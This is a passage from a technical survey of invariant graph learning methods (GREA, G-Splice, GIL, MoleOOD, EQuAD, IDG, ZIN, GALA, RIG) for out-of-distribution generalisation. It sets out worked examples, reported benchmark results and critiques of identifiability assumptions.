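On the HIV molecules, with new scaffolds in the test set, GREA achieved an area under the ROC curve of 79.3 ± 0.9 per cent, compared with 77.7 ± 1.8 without recombination and 78.2 ± 1.2 for IRM. Recombination had its largest effect on a set of 595 polymers, where the share of variance explained in predicting how easily oxygen passes through the material rose from 0.40 ± 0.29 to 0.93 ± 0.02. However, Liu and colleagues split the polymers at random, so this result shows that recombination helps when data are scarce but doesn't test whether it helps under a distribution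 shift.

### A recombination by hand

Suppose the training data consist of ten houses, nine on trees and one on a ladder, and ten cycles, nine on ladders and one on a tree. A rule that uses only the base classifies 90% of these graphs correctly. As in the CIGA example, we describe each graph by four numbers, the amounts of house, cycle, tree and ladder in it. A house on a tree is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a cycle on a ladder is (0, 1, 0, 1).

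With a correct split, the house on a tree supplies the invariant part (1, 0, 0, 0), and the cycle on a ladder supplies the remainder (0, 0, 0, 1). Their sum is (1, 0, 0, 1), a house on a ladder with the label "house", which is rare in the original data. Combining each of the twenty invariant parts with each of the twenty remainders gives 400 examples. Each motif now appears on a tree in half of its examples and on a ladder in the other half, so the base no longer predicts the label.

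Now suppose the extractor leaves half of each base in the invariant part. The house on a tree supplies (1, 0, ½, 0), the cycle on a ladder supplies the remainder (0, 0, 0, ½), and their sum is (1, 0, ½, ½). In 200 of the 400 examples the two halves of the base differ in this way and cancel out. In the other 200 they match, and the base still agrees with the label 90% of the time. The best rule that looks only at the base is therefore right in 180 + 100 = 280 of the 400 cases:

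| Training examples | Accuracy of the best base-only rule |
|---|---|
| Original graphs | 90% |
| Recombined, correct split | 50% |
| Recombined, half of the base left in | 70% |
| Invariant parts alone, half of the base left in | 90% |

GREA trains on the examples in both of the last two rows, so the shortcut is weakened in one part of the loss but keeps its full strength in the other. Recombination varies only what the extractor has discarded, so it changes nothing if the extractor leaves the entire base in the invariant part. DIR's variance term does not penalise this mistake, because the loss is the same whichever remainder DIR attaches. The size limit therefore has to force the base out. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* that in the extreme case where the extractor swaps the two parts, recombination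 destroys the motif's link with the label and keeps the base's.

### G-Splice: graphs beyond the training range

DIR and GREA can only rearrange parts that already occur in the training data, which doesn't help if the test graphs are larger than any of the training graphs. *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with G-Splice, which produces complete new graphs outside the training range. G-Splice requires environment labels, so it can make up for too few environments but not for missing labels.

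G-Splice first compares pairs of graphs. In two graphs with the same class label but different environments, the most similar subgraphs should be the invariant ones. In two graphs from the same environment with different class labels, they should be the spurious ones. Networks trained on such pairs then extract both kinds of subgraph. Another network predicts how many edges should join the pieces, and a generative model places those edges. The new graphs are of three kinds:

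- an invariant subgraph alone, which is smaller than the original graph;
- an invariant subgraph joined to several spurious ones;
- several whole graphs joined together.

These graphs form up to three new environments. The classifier trains on the old and new environments together, optionally with the V-REx penalty.

A graph of the second kind keeps the label of its invariant subgraph. A graph made from several whole graphs gets the average of their labels, so a house graph joined to a cycle graph is labelled half "house" and half "cycle". Li and colleagues call the underlying assumption "causal additivity". It suits labels that depend on whether a motif is present, but it fails for solubility in water, because attaching more carbon chains can make a soluble molecule insoluble.

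A companion method, FeatX, extrapolates node features. It selects features that vary a lot within a class but little within an environment. It then takes two graphs of the same class from different environments, where a selected feature has values x₁ and x₂, and creates the new value (1 + λ)x₁ − λx₂. With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and λ = 0.5, the new value is 2, which lies outside the interval from 3 to 5.

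When the test graphs in GOOD-Motif were larger than the training graphs, G-Splice scored 86.5 ± 2.7% and ERM 51.7 ± 2.3%. On HIV molecules split by size, the area under the ROC curve was 64.5 ± 1.4 for G-Splice and 59.9 ± 2.9 for ERM. The much larger gain on GOOD-Motif is plausible because a motif indicates the same label however many bases surround it.

### Inferring environments: GIL and MoleOOD

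EIIL inferred environments from the mistakes of a reference model. GIL, a graph method from 2022, infers them from estimated spurious subgraphs instead. According to *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* (2022), an extractor separates the estimated spurious subgraph from the rest of each graph, GIL infers an environment for each spurious subgraph, and all the modules train jointly. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the inference step as unsupervised clustering. On SPMotif, ideal clustering would put graphs with trees, ladders and wheels into three separate clusters.

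Given these clusters, GIL solves

minimise the mean of R^e over e + λ·tr Var(∇_θ R^e),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The second term takes the gradient of the risk in each environment and adds up, over all parameters, how much the gradients vary between environments. It is zero if every environment would change the parameters in the same way.

This penalty has the same weakness as V-REx. In the three-variable regression, a large λ leads to a model that predicts Y from its effect.

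The clusters themselves can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the label is the shape with 25% noise, and the colour copies the label 90% of the time. If the clustering works perfectly, one inferred environment contains all the examples with colour 1 and the other all those with colour 0. Among examples with shape 1, the label is then 1 in 96% of cases in the first environment and 25% in the second. Shape therefore fails the invariance test, while a classifier that uses both shape and colour is the best possible one in both environments. This happens because the inferred environment is a copy of the spurious feature, whereas a real environment only influences it. If the colour copied the shape instead of the label, the figure would be 75% in both environments and shape would pass. Clustering by colour is therefore safer when the invariant features are fully informative, as shape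 would be here.

Reported results for GIL vary widely. On GOOD-Motif with new bases, Qiu and colleagues report 64.2 ± 6.0% for GIL and 63.8 ± 10.4% for ERM, while Li and colleagues report 38.6 ± 10.6% for GIL and 68.7 ± 3.4% for ERM. Neither comparison shows a clear gain over ERM. Clustering may not be the only cause, because when Gui and colleagues put GIL's penalty into the same network as LECI and supplied the recorded environment labels, it reached only 56.0 ± 3.6%, compared with LECI's 84.6%. On drug molecules from new assays, the two methods were almost equal, at 73.2 ± 0.1 and 73.5 ± 0.2.

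MoleOOD, also from 2022, infers a hidden environment e for each molecule and does not rely on an extracted subgraph. It trains two predictors, one that sees only the molecule G and one that also receives e. As Gui and colleagues write the objective, it minimises the average of

|log q(y | G) − E[log p(y | G, e)]|,

plus β times the ordinary loss of q averaged over the inferred environments. Here q is the first predictor, p is the second, and the expectation is over the inferred environment. If q gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and p gives it 0.95, the gap is 0.31. A gap of zero means that knowing the environment does not help, which is what invariance requires. But the gap is also zero if the method assigns every molecule to the same environment, and a shortcut would then go unnoticed.

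Chen and colleagues report that both GIL and MoleOOD did worse than ERM in their experiments, and they prove that inferring environments from pooled data cannot work without further assumptions.

### Learning the spurious part first

Spurious features are often easier to learn than the invariant subgraph, so some methods learn them first and then remove them. Like DIR and GREA, these methods need only graphs and class labels, but they depend on the first stage correctly learning the spurious features.

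DisC (2022) splits each graph in two with an edge mask and trains one network on each part. The loss for the spurious part favours easily learned examples. Chen and colleagues say DisC suits severe bias, where the spurious features S follow the label Y more closely than the invariant features C do, so H(S | Y) < H(C | Y). CIGA assumes the opposite inequality, which holds in SPMotif but not in the graph version of Colored MNIST. A user without environment labels seldom knows which inequality holds.

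EQuAD (2024) first learns the spurious features by self-supervision, without using the class labels. This stage follows the infomax principle, which favours a representation that keeps as much information about the graph as possible. If the base is much larger than the motif, most of that information concerns the base. The second stage learns the invariant features by "unlearning" what the first stage found. LIRS, a later method from the same group, additionally trains a model with ERM and removes the spurious features from the ERM features.

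In terms of the four numbers used above, ERM might represent a house on a tree as (1, 0, 1, 0) and the self-supervised stage might represent it as (0, 0, 1, 0). Removing the self-supervised representation from the ERM one leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which represents the house. But self-supervision doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. If the motif makes up a large part of the graph, the self-supervised stage will represent it too, and the second stage will remove it. In many molecules, the functional group is not much smaller than the rest of the molecule.

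In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, EQuAD reached 49.0 ± 2.4% on digits with new colours, compared with 27.8 ± 3.2% for ERM. On GOOD-Motif with new bases, EQuAD reached 67.1 ± 10.1%, which is within the spread of ERM's 63.8 ± 10.4%, while LIRS reached 75.5 ± 2.2%.

### IDG: the size of a representation as a gauge of shift

Qiu and colleagues propose IDG, a method that looks for causal subgraphs without building or inferring environments. They claim that the distribution of causal subgraphs changes less between environments than that of any other subgraphs, and that a GNN produces shorter vectors for unfamiliar inputs. If both claims hold, the length of a vector, or its norm, could indicate which subgraph is causal.

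The extractor keeps a fixed share of the edges, half by default, and a second GNN turns the selected subgraph into a vector h. Each pass through the data has two stages. First the predictor trains on the classification loss R_c while the extractor stays fixed. Then the extractor trains while the predictor stays fixed, on the loss

R_c − 0.1·log‖h‖ + 0.01·L_comp,

where L_comp pushes the edge weights towards 0 or 1. Doubling the norm of h lowers this loss by 0.07.

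Qiu and colleagues present the first claim as a theorem. One of its assumptions is that environmental changes affect the non-causal part more than the causal part, which is already close to the conclusion. The theorem also covers selections that omit some of the causal subgraph, which need a different argument. By any standard measure, dropping part of a subgraph can't increase the difference between its distributions in two environments, and an empty selection doesn't shift at all. For these selections, the proof instead compares the joint distribution of subgraph and label across environments. This is reasonable, but the norm of h doesn't measure differences in that joint distribution.

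Three observations support the second claim. In GNNs trained with ERM, the average norm was lower on shifted test graphs than on training graphs, both for the two versions of GOOD-Motif and for a set of sentences represented as graphs. When Qiu and colleagues replaced a share of the edges, chosen at random, with new ones, norm and accuracy both fell as the share increased. They also found that the weight matrices of trained GNNs are close to low rank, so they respond strongly to inputs in a few directions and weakly to all others. In their example, a matrix turns the input (1, 0, 0) into a vector of length √2 and the input (0, 0, 1) into zero, although both inputs have length 1.

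These observations compare training graphs with unfamiliar ones, but IDG maximises the norm on the training graphs. In those graphs, a tree that occurs under most houses is as familiar as the houses, and a network that relies on trees responds strongly to it. Qiu and colleagues argue that only causal features can supply a strong signal across all the training environments. That may hold if the bases are very diverse, but a shortcut common to all those environments would also supply a strong signal. The rewiring experiment doesn't separate the effects of motifs and bases either, because it alters both. The norm also depends on things other than familiarity. If a network adds up its node vectors, the vector for ethanol in the earlier example, (5, 2), has a length of 5.4 and that for propanol, (8, 2), a length of 8.2, though both molecules have the same hydroxyl group.

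IDG nevertheless reached 82.5 ± 3.3% on GOOD-Motif with new bases, against 63.8 ± 10.4% for ERM. This is close to the 84.6 ± 2.2% that Gui and colleagues report for LECI, which uses environment labels.

When Qiu and colleagues removed the norm term, accuracy on GOOD-Motif fell from 77.8% to 76.1%. ERM scored 53.5%, so the extractor and the other parts of the training account for nearly all of the gain over ERM. They label this test as the one with new bases, but its scores don't match their main results, and the ERM figure is the one they give elsewhere for larger graphs. The norm term mattered more for digits with new colours, where removing it lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.6%, and for one set of drug molecules, where the score fell from 80.5 to 76.6. They report no standard deviations for these comparisons. On new bases, the norm term also raised the share of motif edges that IDG found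 from 40% to 44%, and the share of selected edges that belonged to a motif from 69% to 74%.

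## When the invariant subgraph cannot be identified

DIR, GREA, GIL and MoleOOD all work from pooled data, without a record of which environment each graph came from. Without that record, it is sometimes impossible to identify the invariant features, because two different sets of environments can produce identical pooled data but have different invariant features.

### One dataset, two explanations

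Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example for vectors, based on Colored MNIST. An image has a shape and a colour, and each either matches the label or does not:

| Shape | Colour | Share of the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 63.75% |
| matches | does not match | 11.25% |
| does not match | matches | 21.25% |
| does not match | does not match | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. These data could have arisen in two ways:

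- Shape causes the label, with 25% noise. Colour is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour causes the label, with 15% noise. Shape is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the environments are equally large, both processes give exactly the shares in the table. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data receives the same input either way, so it can't return shape in one case and colour in the other. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment. A classifier based on colour will then be right 85% of the time if colour is the cause and 10% of the time if shape is. Environment labels solve the problem because only the spurious feature's accuracy changes between environments.

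Lin and colleagues prove that whenever the spurious features are related to the label, another data-generating process with different invariant features produces the same pooled distribution.

They also built the mirror image of Colored MNIST, called MCOLOR, in which colour determines the label and shape is spurious. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
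|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

LfF gives more weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong. EIIL divides the data by the mistakes of a reference model, which relies mainly on colour in both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. EIIL therefore discards colour in both datasets, which is correct for Colored MNIST but a serious mistake for MCOLOR. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both.

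### Auxiliary information

Many datasets without environment labels still record something about each example's origin, such as a date or a location. The method of Lin and colleagues, also called ZIN, uses such a variable Z to infer environments. A small network ρ turns Z into probabilities of belonging to each of K environments (two by default). The predictor then minimises

R(w∘Φ) + λ·Σₖ [Rₖ(w∘Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ∘Φ)],

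where Rₖ is the risk in inferred environment k and wₖ is the best classifier for that environment alone. The sum measures how much each environment would gain from a classifier of its own. While the predictor tries to make this gain small, ρ tries to make it large, so ρ looks for the division under which the features appear least stable.

For methods that select features from a list, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant ones under two conditions, given some technical assumptions:

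- once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z adds information about the label;
- for every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

They also prove that ZIN fails if either condition does not hold. Dividing the data by the label violates the first condition, and so does choosing an environment freely for each example, as EIIL does. Clustering by colour failed for the same reason in the earlier example where colour copied the label, since colour added information about the label even when shape was known.

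In a synthetic test where the strength of the shortcut changed over time, ZIN used the time index as Z. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. In a more realistic test, the task was to recognise smiles in CelebA portraits, where gender was the shortcut. ZIN received other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. With one annotation, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, it reached 67.3%, still below the 75.0% of IRM, whose environments were based on gender.

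The choice of Z matters too. In classifying land cover from satellite data, using location as Z gave 66.1% accuracy on a new continent, while using climate variables gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues say climate variables did worse because climate itself helps predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

### The same ambiguity in graphs

In their 2023 paper on generated and inferred environments, Chen and colleagues argue that auxiliary information for graphs is often missing or expensive to collect, and that nobody can verify whether it meets the required conditions without making further assumptions. They look for assumptions about the graphs that would make auxiliary information unnecessary.

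The test case is the two-piece graph, which has a label of +1 or −1 with equal probability and consists of two joined pieces, the motif and the base. Each piece has one form for each label, for example a house or a cycle for the motif and a tree or a ladder for the base. The motif takes the wrong form with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and the base does so with probability β, which varies. The pair (α, β) therefore describes an environment completely. The motif is only partially informative (PIIF), since the base still helps to predict the label when the motif is known.

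In the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the motif's error rate stays at 0.2 while the base's rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and a learner with environment labels can detect this difference. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives (0.2, 0.2), so the two pieces are equally accurate. If their roles are swapped, the base is wrong 20% of the time in both environments, and the motif is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. The pooled data then have the same joint distribution of graphs and labels as before, but the invariant piece is now the base. Any algorithm that uses only the pooled data therefore fails in one of the two cases.

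Recombination, as in DIR and GREA, can't resolve the ambiguity and may make it worse by reinforcing whichever choice the extractor has already made. Suppose the environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), which pool to (0.25, 0.15), and there are 100 graphs with each label. The base is now the better predictor, so the extractor may well wrongly select it as the invariant piece. Recombination then attaches each of the 200 bases to all 200 motifs, and every new graph keeps the label of the graph that supplied its base. Half of the motifs are houses and half are cycles, so the motif matches the new label only half the time, while the base is still wrong 15% of the time. The generated environment is therefore (0.5, 0.15), in which the motif, the true cause, doesn't help predict the label. A correct split would have given (0.25, 0.5).

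### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to exclude such cases. *Variation sufficiency* requires that every spurious subgraph's relation to the label differs between at least two training environments, while the invariant subgraph's relation stays the same. If a base mispredicted the label 10% of the time in every training environment, even environment labels would not show that it is spurious.

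The variation sufficiency assumption concerns subgraphs, but a network can also compute functions of them. In the example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, two spurious features each changed their relation to the label, but the relation between their sum and the label stayed the same. A graph with two such features satisfies the assumption, yet a GNN could still use the sum as a shortcut.

Even when the invariant part can be identified in principle, there may be no fast algorithm for finding it. Zhou and colleagues construct hard problems for vectors with environment labels, in which the spurious feature is the label times a factor that depends on the environment, plus noise. That feature is easy to detect by comparing environments, but it is hard to find the few inputs, among many, whose combination predicts the label.

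*Variation consistency* requires the two pieces to differ in how closely they follow the label in every training environment. In the notation of the CIGA theorem, this is H(C | Y) ≠ H(S | Y), where C is the hidden variable behind the invariant subgraph and S the one behind the spurious subgraph. As written, the condition doesn't exclude the example that motivated it, because 0.2 differs from both 0.1 and 0.3. But Chen and colleagues explain that they want the same piece to follow the label more closely in every environment. This stricter version excludes the example, because the base is the more accurate piece in one environment and the less accurate piece in the other.

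They consider the stricter requirement realistic for molecules because data collection is unlikely to reverse the order of a functional group and a scaffold. They call the two assumptions minimal and say that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues.

A short calculation shows that it does not. The pooled error rates (0.25, 0.15) can arise in two ways:

| Cause of the label | Motif's error rates | Base's error rates | More accurate piece |
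|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.10 and 0.20 | base, in both environments |
| Base | 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.15 and 0.15 | base, in both environments |

In each row, only the spurious piece varies, so variation sufficiency holds. The base is the more accurate piece in all four environments, so variation consistency also holds, even in its stricter form. But the pooled data are identical. The numbers come from Lin and colleagues, with the motif replacing shape and the base replacing colour.

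Consistency guarantees that the piece that is more accurate in the pooled data is also more accurate in each environment, but it doesn't establish whether that piece is the cause, which a learner also needs to determine or assume. CIGA assumes that the more accurate piece is the cause, while DisC assumes the opposite. Chen and colleagues designed GALA (Graph invAriant Learning Assistant) to work in both cases.

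### How GALA chooses its pairs

GALA first trains an assistant, usually an ordinary GNN trained with ERM, and freezes it. It then trains an extractor and a classifier with the contrastive loss of CIGA, but uses the assistant's predictions to choose which graphs to compare:

- it pulls together the extracted subgraphs of graphs that have the same label but different assistant predictions;
- it pushes apart those of graphs that have different labels but the same assistant prediction.

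If most houses are attached to trees, the assistant will probably predict "house" for any graph with a tree. A house on a tree and a house on a ladder then have the same label but different predictions, and they share only the house. CIGA would mostly pair houses on trees with other houses on trees.

GALA starts with ten passes of ordinary training because the contrastive loss can otherwise prevent the network from learning anything. If the assistant model makes few mistakes, GALA repeats the graphs that model got wrong two to four times. GALA can use clusters of the assistant model's graph vectors instead of its predicted labels.

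The pooled data (0.25, 0.15) show what this choice of pairs does. When the two pieces disagree, the base is right more often, so a well-trained assistant follows the base. The table gives the share of pairs in which both graphs have the same form of each piece:

| Pairs | Same motif | Same base |
|---|---|---|
| CIGA, pulled together | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| CIGA, pushed apart | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| GALA, pulled together | 62.5% | 0% |
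| GALA, pushed apart | 37.5% | 100% |

The contrastive loss favours a piece that is alike in the pairs it pulls together and different in the pairs it pushes apart. That piece is the base with CIGA's pairs and the motif with GALA's. The table depends only on the pooled data, so this holds whichever piece causes the label. In this idealised case, CIGA is right if the base is the cause and GALA is right if the motif is.

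### What the theorem adds

Chen and colleagues prove that GALA finds the invariant subgraph under both of their assumptions, given the graph-generation model from CIGA and a known size for the invariant subgraph. But their theorem also has a condition on the two subsets that the assistant creates, the graphs it classifies correctly (p) and those it gets wrong (n):

I(G_sᵖ; G_sⁿ | Y) = 0,

where G_sᵖ and G_sⁿ are the most predictive spurious subgraphs in the two subsets. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, because the quantity is zero for any independently drawn graphs of the same class. GALA's objective, which maximises I(Ĝ_cᵖ; Ĝ_cⁿ | Y), has the same defect as CIGA's, and again the contrastive loss does the actual work.

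The condition probably means that spurious subgraphs no longer resemble each other across the two subsets, while invariant ones still do. Under this reading, it settles the ambiguous case. The condition holds if the motif is the cause, because the assistant's mistakes then separate graphs by their base, which is spurious. It fails if the base is the cause, since the mistakes then separate graphs by the invariant subgraph. The condition therefore amounts to assuming that the assistant's mistakes show which subgraph is spurious.

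Variation sufficiency holds under both explanations of the pooled data, but the condition holds under only one. The condition therefore can't be a consequence of variation sufficiency, although Chen and colleagues describe it as essentially that.

### GALA's results

For their main test, Chen and colleagues generated two-piece graphs with three classes. Each dataset has two numbers, the strength of the invariant correlation and the strength of the spurious one. In the test data the spurious piece is unrelated to the label. XGNN is an extractor and classifier trained with ERM alone, and CIGA here means CIGAv1. These are the test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs:

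| Method | {0.8, 0.6}, invariant stronger | {0.8, 0.7}, invariant stronger | {0.8, 0.9}, spurious stronger | {0.7, 0.9}, spurious stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 ± 0.5 | 75.7 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 1.2 | 42.7 ± 3.8 |
| XGNN | 83.8 ± 0.6 | 83.1 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 38.3 ± 1.7 |
| GREA | 82.9 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.5 | 50.3 ± 1.7 | 39.0 ± 1.2 |
| GIL | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 1.2 | 51.8 ± 4.3 | 40.1 ± 2.6 |
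| MoleOOD | 49.9 ± 2.3 | 49.9 ± 7.3 | 38.5 ± 4.3 | 34.8 ± 1.7 |
| DisC | 60.5 ± 17.9 | 54.3 ± 15.0 | 45.1 ± 7.8 | 39.4 ± 8.6 |
| CIGA | 84.0 ± 0.5 | 83.2 ± 0.3 | 57.9 ± 3.4 | 43.6 ± 3.2 |
| GALA | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 83.7 ± 0.4 | 76.4 ± 3.5 | 72.5 ± 1.1 |

GALA is far ahead when the spurious correlation is stronger, beating CIGA by 29 points at {0.7, 0.9}. GREA and GIL stay within about three points of XGNN throughout, so generating or inferring environments added almost nothing to the extractor. DisC doesn't do well even when the spurious correlation dominates, which is where it should. Chen and colleagues think DisC destroys too much of what the network has learned.

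When the invariant correlation is stronger, GALA and CIGA perform about equally. The calculation above implies that GALA should fail here, since a good assistant should follow the invariant piece. The validation data may explain why it doesn't. Chen and colleagues used validation graphs to choose the weight of the contrastive loss, the type of assistant and the way of forming pairs. The spurious strength in these graphs was 0.2 lower than in training, with a minimum of one third, so settings that made the network rely on the spurious piece would have scored poorly. A weak contrastive loss or an uninformative assistant would leave a model close to XGNN, which already reaches 83.8%.

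The validation set is in effect a second environment. Researchers can use it to learn which correlation changes, and the impossibility results show that pooled data lacks this information. All the methods in the table had access to the same validation set, so the comparison is fair. But the results don't show that GALA can identify the invariant subgraph from the pooled training data alone.

The same question applies to the graph version of Colored MNIST, whose training data have exactly the ambiguous error rates. As in the CIGA experiments, its validation images have the same reversed colours as the test images. GALA reached 68.9% on it, compared with 21.6% for ERM and 15.8% for CIGA. If colour had determined the label, as in MCOLOR, an assistant model that relied on colour would have led GALA to rely on shape.

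On six DrugOOD datasets of drug molecules, GALA scored between 0.8 and 3.8 points above ERM, with standard deviations of up to 2.9 points. Pairs based on predicted labels generally worked better on these datasets than pairs based on clusters. The molecules come from many environments, and the assistant's vectors did not form clear groups that matched those environments.

### RIG: redundant information

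Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, build on GALA with a method called RIG. They use partial information decomposition, which divides what two variables A and B jointly reveal about a label Y into four parts:

I(Y; A, B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

Redundant information about Y is available from either A or B alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. The information unique to A is the minimum of I(Y; A | B) over all joint distributions with the same (Y, A) and (Y, B) marginals. The redundant information is I(Y; A) minus this unique information.

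In the pooled data (0.25, 0.15), the motif contains 0.19 bits of information about the label and the base contains 0.39. Flipping the base's form in one graph out of seven would make it only as accurate as the motif. The motif therefore has no unique information, and all of its 0.19 bits are redundant with the base. The base has 0.20 bits of unique information, and only the two together provide another 0.10 bits.

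CIGAv2 rewards all the information that the remainder has about the label. Halder and colleagues argue that this can draw invariant edges into the remainder, because unique information counts as well. RIG rewards only the redundant part:

maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y) + Red(Y : Ĝ_c, Ĝ_s),
subject to GALA's contrastive condition.

It also drops CIGAv2's requirement that the remainder be no more predictive than the extracted subgraph, since a spurious subgraph can be the more predictive one when the invariant features are only partially informative. For the ambiguous data, the objective has these values in bits:

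| Extracted subgraph | I(Ĝ_c; Y) | Redundant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Motif | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Base | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Redundancy is the same whichever piece the extractor selects, so it can't identify the invariant one. The sum favours the base, which is more predictive, even if the motif is the cause. RIG therefore depends on the contrastive condition to find the invariant subgraph, and it inherits GALA's assumption that the assistant model's mistakes reveal the spurious one. Halder and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, along with the lack of a proof that training converges.

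After a warm-up with the classification loss, training alternates between two steps. In the first, the extractor stays fixed while two encoders learn to map the extracted subgraph and the remainder to the same vector, from which a classifier predicts the label. The information about the label in this shared vector is an estimate of the redundant information. In the second step, the encoders stay fixed while the extractor trains on the classification loss, the estimated redundancy and the contrastive loss.

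RIG improves only slightly on GALA. Halder and colleagues report 77.8 ± 1.8% for RIG and 76.5 ± 1.9% for GALA at {0.8, 0.9}, and 65.6 ± 4.5% for RIG and 64.4 ± 4.8% for GALA at {0.7, 0.9}. Without the step that estimates redundancy, RIG still reached 77.0 ± 2.0% at {0.8, 0.9}. RIG was 0.3 to 1.7 points better than GALA on five of the six sets of drug molecules and slightly worse on the other.

Rewarding redundancy may also lead RIG to split the motif between the two parts. Information that both parts carry counts as redundant, so the split can raise the objective, as it can with CIGAv2's sum. At {0.8, 0.9}, RIG's remainder alone was enough to predict 56.8% of the test labels correctly. The spurious piece is unrelated to the label in the test data and would allow only 33.3%, so the remainder must have contained information from the invariant piece. Halder and colleagues nevertheless interpret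 their measurements as evidence that RIG separates the two subgraphs effectively.

### Size instead of strength

An assumption that doesn't involve the label can also determine whether the motif or the base is the invariant subgraph. In *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier methods for presupposing how strongly the spurious features correlate with the label. Their method, EQuAD, instead assumes that the spurious subgraph is larger than the invariant one, and learns the spurious features first by self-supervision.

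Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose each node's vector carries more information about its own piece than about the other piece, by at least δ_l and at most δ_r bits. If

|G_s| / |G_c| > δ_r / δ_l,

where |G_s| and |G_c| are the sizes of the two subgraphs, the self-supervised representation contains only spurious features. If the difference is between 0.2 and 0.4 bits, for example, the base must be more than twice as large as the motif. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables behind the two pieces have equal entropy and that the representation has room for only a limited number of features, which it fills with whatever most nodes have in common.

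As a check, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on such representations of SPMotif graphs. Its test accuracy stayed below 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so the representations contained little information about the motif.

We could settle the ambiguous case by assuming that the smaller piece is the cause, regardless of how accurately it predicts the label. The impossibility result would still apply, because the same data could have arisen with the larger piece as the cause. The assumption is plausible for properties that depend on a small functional group. It is doubtful for solubility in water, which also depends on the carbon chain that makes up most of a molecule such as octanol.

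## Predicting labels of nodes inside one connected graph

When the task is to predict node labels, the training examples are usually nodes in one connected graph and their ego-graphs overlap, so a method like CIGA has no separate graphs to compare. The training graph may also come from a single environment, such as one country's users, and then IRM and V-REx have no differences between environments to learn from.

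### Ego-graphs as examples

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, turn the nodes into examples by cutting the graph into ego-graphs. For a node v, the input G_v contains the features of every node within L steps of v and the edges between those nodes. The target is v's label, y_v. In their account, the environment e first produces the whole graph, and each node then receives a label from the distribution p(y | G_v, e). The goal is a predictor f that minimises

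max over e of E[(1/|V|) Σᵥ ℓ(f(G_v), y_v)],

where V is the set of nodes and ℓ is the loss. The ego-graphs may overlap, but the labels must be independent of one another given the ego-graphs. This fails in a social network if people copy their friends' behaviour directly.

An ego-graph has layers: the node itself, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Wu and colleagues assume that each layer contains some causal features. For a node u that is l steps from v, a function h_l extracts these from u's feature vector x_u, which gives the starting value r_u⁽⁰⁾ = h_l(x_u). L rounds of message passing then combine the values:

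r_u⁽ᵗ⁾ = Γ{r_w⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ : w is u or a neighbour of u},

where Γ is a function, such as the average, that ignores the order of the neighbours. The label must be a function of the final value at the centre, r_v⁽ᴸ⁾, plus independent noise, and its distribution given that value must be the same in every environment. Because h_l depends on distance, one paper can contribute different features to different predictions. Its full text might matter for its own subject, but only its title for the subject of a paper that cites it.

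### An example with two features

To show what goes wrong with ERM, Wu and colleagues give each node a causal feature a and a spurious feature b:

y_v = average of a_u + noise
b_v = average of y_u + noise + ε

Both averages run over v and its neighbours. The noise terms have variance 1, and ε has mean zero and a variance σ² that depends on the environment. In a citation network, a might describe where a paper was published and b how often others cite it. The predictor is a one-layer GNN that averages θ₁a_u + θ₂b_u over the same nodes, and the ideal weights are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.

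Wu and colleagues' derivation leads to the risk

R = M(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² + (1 − θ₂)² + θ₂²(1 + σ²),

where M is the mean square of the averaged causal feature. ERM minimises the average risk with θ₁ = (1 + σ²)/(2 + σ²) and θ₂ = 1/(2 + σ²), where σ² is now the average over the environments. With two equally common environments, σ² = 1 and σ² = 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The errors are 0.69 and 0.81, lower than the causal rule's error of 1. In a new environment with σ² = 99, the ERM predictor's error rises to 6.8, while the causal rule's error stays at 1.

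Only the last term of R depends on the environment, so the variance of the risk is zero exactly when θ₂ = 0. Wu and colleagues' formula then allows any θ₁, so minimising the variance alone does not guarantee the ideal weights, although they state that it does. The V-REx objective also includes the mean risk, and minimising that sets θ₁ to 1. V-REx failed on the three-variable regression because the label noise varied between environments, but it works here because the noise is constant.

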